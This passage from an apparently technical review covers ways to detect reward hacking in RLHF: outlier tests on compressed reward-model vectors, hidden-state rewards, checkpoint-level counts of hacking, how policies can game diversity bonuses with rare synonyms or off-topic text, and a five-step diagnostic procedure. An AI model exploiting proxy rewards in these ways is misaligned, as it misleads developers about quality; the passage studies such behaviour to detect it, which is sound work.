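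Other methods look inside a model and need no gold score for each response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each response into a short vector, z, which should keep only what matters to human preference. They measure how unusual a response is by

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean vector of the supervised model's responses and Σ describes their spread in each direction. D is called the Mahalanobis distance. A response counts as an outlier if, under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the supervised model's responses would lie so far out. The researchers report that exploitative responses stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets, while ordinary responses from trained policies did not. They propose stopping training when the share of outliers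 grows.

GPT-4, which has format biases of its own, decided which responses were exploitative. The method also tests responses one at a time, so it could miss a change in proportions. If a policy went from 20% lists to 97%, each list might still look like one the supervised model could have written. Counting formats would easily catch that change, so the two methods complement each other.

Internal signals can also help correct a reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, its internal activity as it processes a response. A small part of the reward model keeps learning as the policy changes. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to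 25.4%, so the hidden states carried useful information.

Huang and colleagues' results bear on two possible signs of over-optimisation, although they didn't test R2M as a detector. The policy trained with R2M moved further from the reference policy and still won more often, so a large KL divergence isn't proof of over-optimisation. They also found that responses to the same prompt grew more alike late in training, until the reward model scored them almost equally. Their method is designed to widen these small score differences, which helps if they reflect quality but could also magnify a slight preference for one layout.

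*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) comes closest to testing the format and diversity statistics. It logged diversity and repetition alongside the proxy reward and the scores of two outside judges. It then classified 1,920 changes in individual responses between checkpoints by whether each score rose or fell. Under aggressive PPO, 14.45% of the changes counted as reward hacking. In three of 12 settings, the average scores at each checkpoint hid such cases.

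If a reward and a judge's score each rose or fell independently at random, the reward would rise while the judge's score fell in a quarter of cases, so some of the 14.45% may be noise. A predictor based on measurements from before each change had a 0.821 chance of ranking a future case of hacking above another change. This is promising, but an unusually high judge's score also tends to fall next time by chance, which alone could make some cases predictable. Comparing predictors with and without the diversity measurements would show what those measurements add.

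### When a diversity statistic becomes a target

A developer who finds that a model's answers have narrowed may want to reward variety. The policy can then raise a diversity score without offering more useful choices. For example, it can increase distinct-n by using rare synonyms, or increase the distance between embeddings by going off topic. Cheng and colleagues' check for repeated text failed in much the same way.

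Requiring a minimum quality score before giving a diversity bonus helps only if the score is sound. If the score comes from the same flawed proxy, the bonus encourages the model to exploit it in many different ways. The model's outputs may then stay varied while the gold measure falls, and an alarm based on loss of diversity would miss the over-optimisation.

Aiming for a human level of variety is safer than maximising it, but a policy can also meet that target in the wrong way. Suppose that people write prose 70% of the time and lists 30%, while a model does the reverse. Both have a collision probability of 0.58, so R is exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

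|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q),

where C is the collision probability, p the target and q the model. A model close to the target must therefore have about the right amount of variety. The reverse doesn't follow, since the two writers in this example differ by 0.34 nats and have no gap in variety at all. For long responses, the KL divergence is often more than 1 nat, and the bound then gives no information.

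A developer who trains on one diversity statistic should monitor a different one. In *Rubric Dropout*, entropy remained useful for comparing runs partly because it wasn't part of any run's reward.

### A diagnostic procedure

No single test separates over-optimisation from specialisation, but a developer can combine several. The tests below start with comparisons that need few resources and end with the measurement that needs the most.

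1. Compare checkpoints at equal KL and length. Begin with the reference policy, to confirm that the narrowing happened during reward training. Then compare the suspect run with one trained on a more trusted reward, at checkpoints equally far from the reference policy. If both have narrowed equally, a flaw in the suspect reward isn't needed to explain it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use a similar comparison, grouping results from eight random seeds by KL divergence before averaging the gold scores. Longer responses tend to have a larger KL divergence because it adds up over tokens, so the comparison should also match length. The unmatched figures are still worth keeping, since matching hides any gain from length itself.

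2. Find which feature predicts reward. One way is to fit

   reward = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …

   to many responses, with a separate constant a for each prompt and a term for each feature f, such as the number of headers. If a header adds 0.03 to the reward and the policy now writes five more of them, headers account for about 0.15 of the gain. Useful candidates include length, markup and single words, like the one that OpenAI's goblin investigation tracked. *One Bias After Another* adds overconfidence, agreement with the user and the styles of particular models, all of which influenced strong reward models. Prompt dependence needs a separate check.

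3. Remove the feature while keeping the content. An editor or another model can turn lists into prose, delete stock phrases or cut padding. Someone should check that every fact and calculation survives. The reference policy's responses need the same edit, a control that Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test lacked.

4. Rescore both sets. Suppose that the edit lowers the reference policy's average reward from 0.25 to 0.23 and the trained policy's from 0.65 to 0.45. The gain from training shrinks from 0.40 to 0.22, so 45% of it depended on the feature. The gold measure should then compare the edited and original versions. If only the proxy reward falls, the policy was gaming the format. If both fall, the format was probably helping readers.

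5. Check a held-out measure on new prompts. The earlier steps can only find features that someone thought to test. Human judgements or known answers are best, and a judge from a different model family is a cheaper substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses three such judges and points to a remaining gap: even a strong judge may follow a rubric correctly and prefer an answer that judges without the rubric consider worse. At least one judge should therefore work without it. If the two policies were equally good, each would win half of the comparisons. Detecting a fall to 45% with 80% probability takes about 800 independent comparisons.

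If the gold measure is still rising with the proxy, the narrowing is probably specialisation, although the developer may want to restore the lost variety for other reasons. If the proxy has risen while the gold measure has stalled or fallen, the policy is over-optimised, even if its answers remain varied. The developer can then return to the checkpoint with the best gold score and repair the reward before training further.
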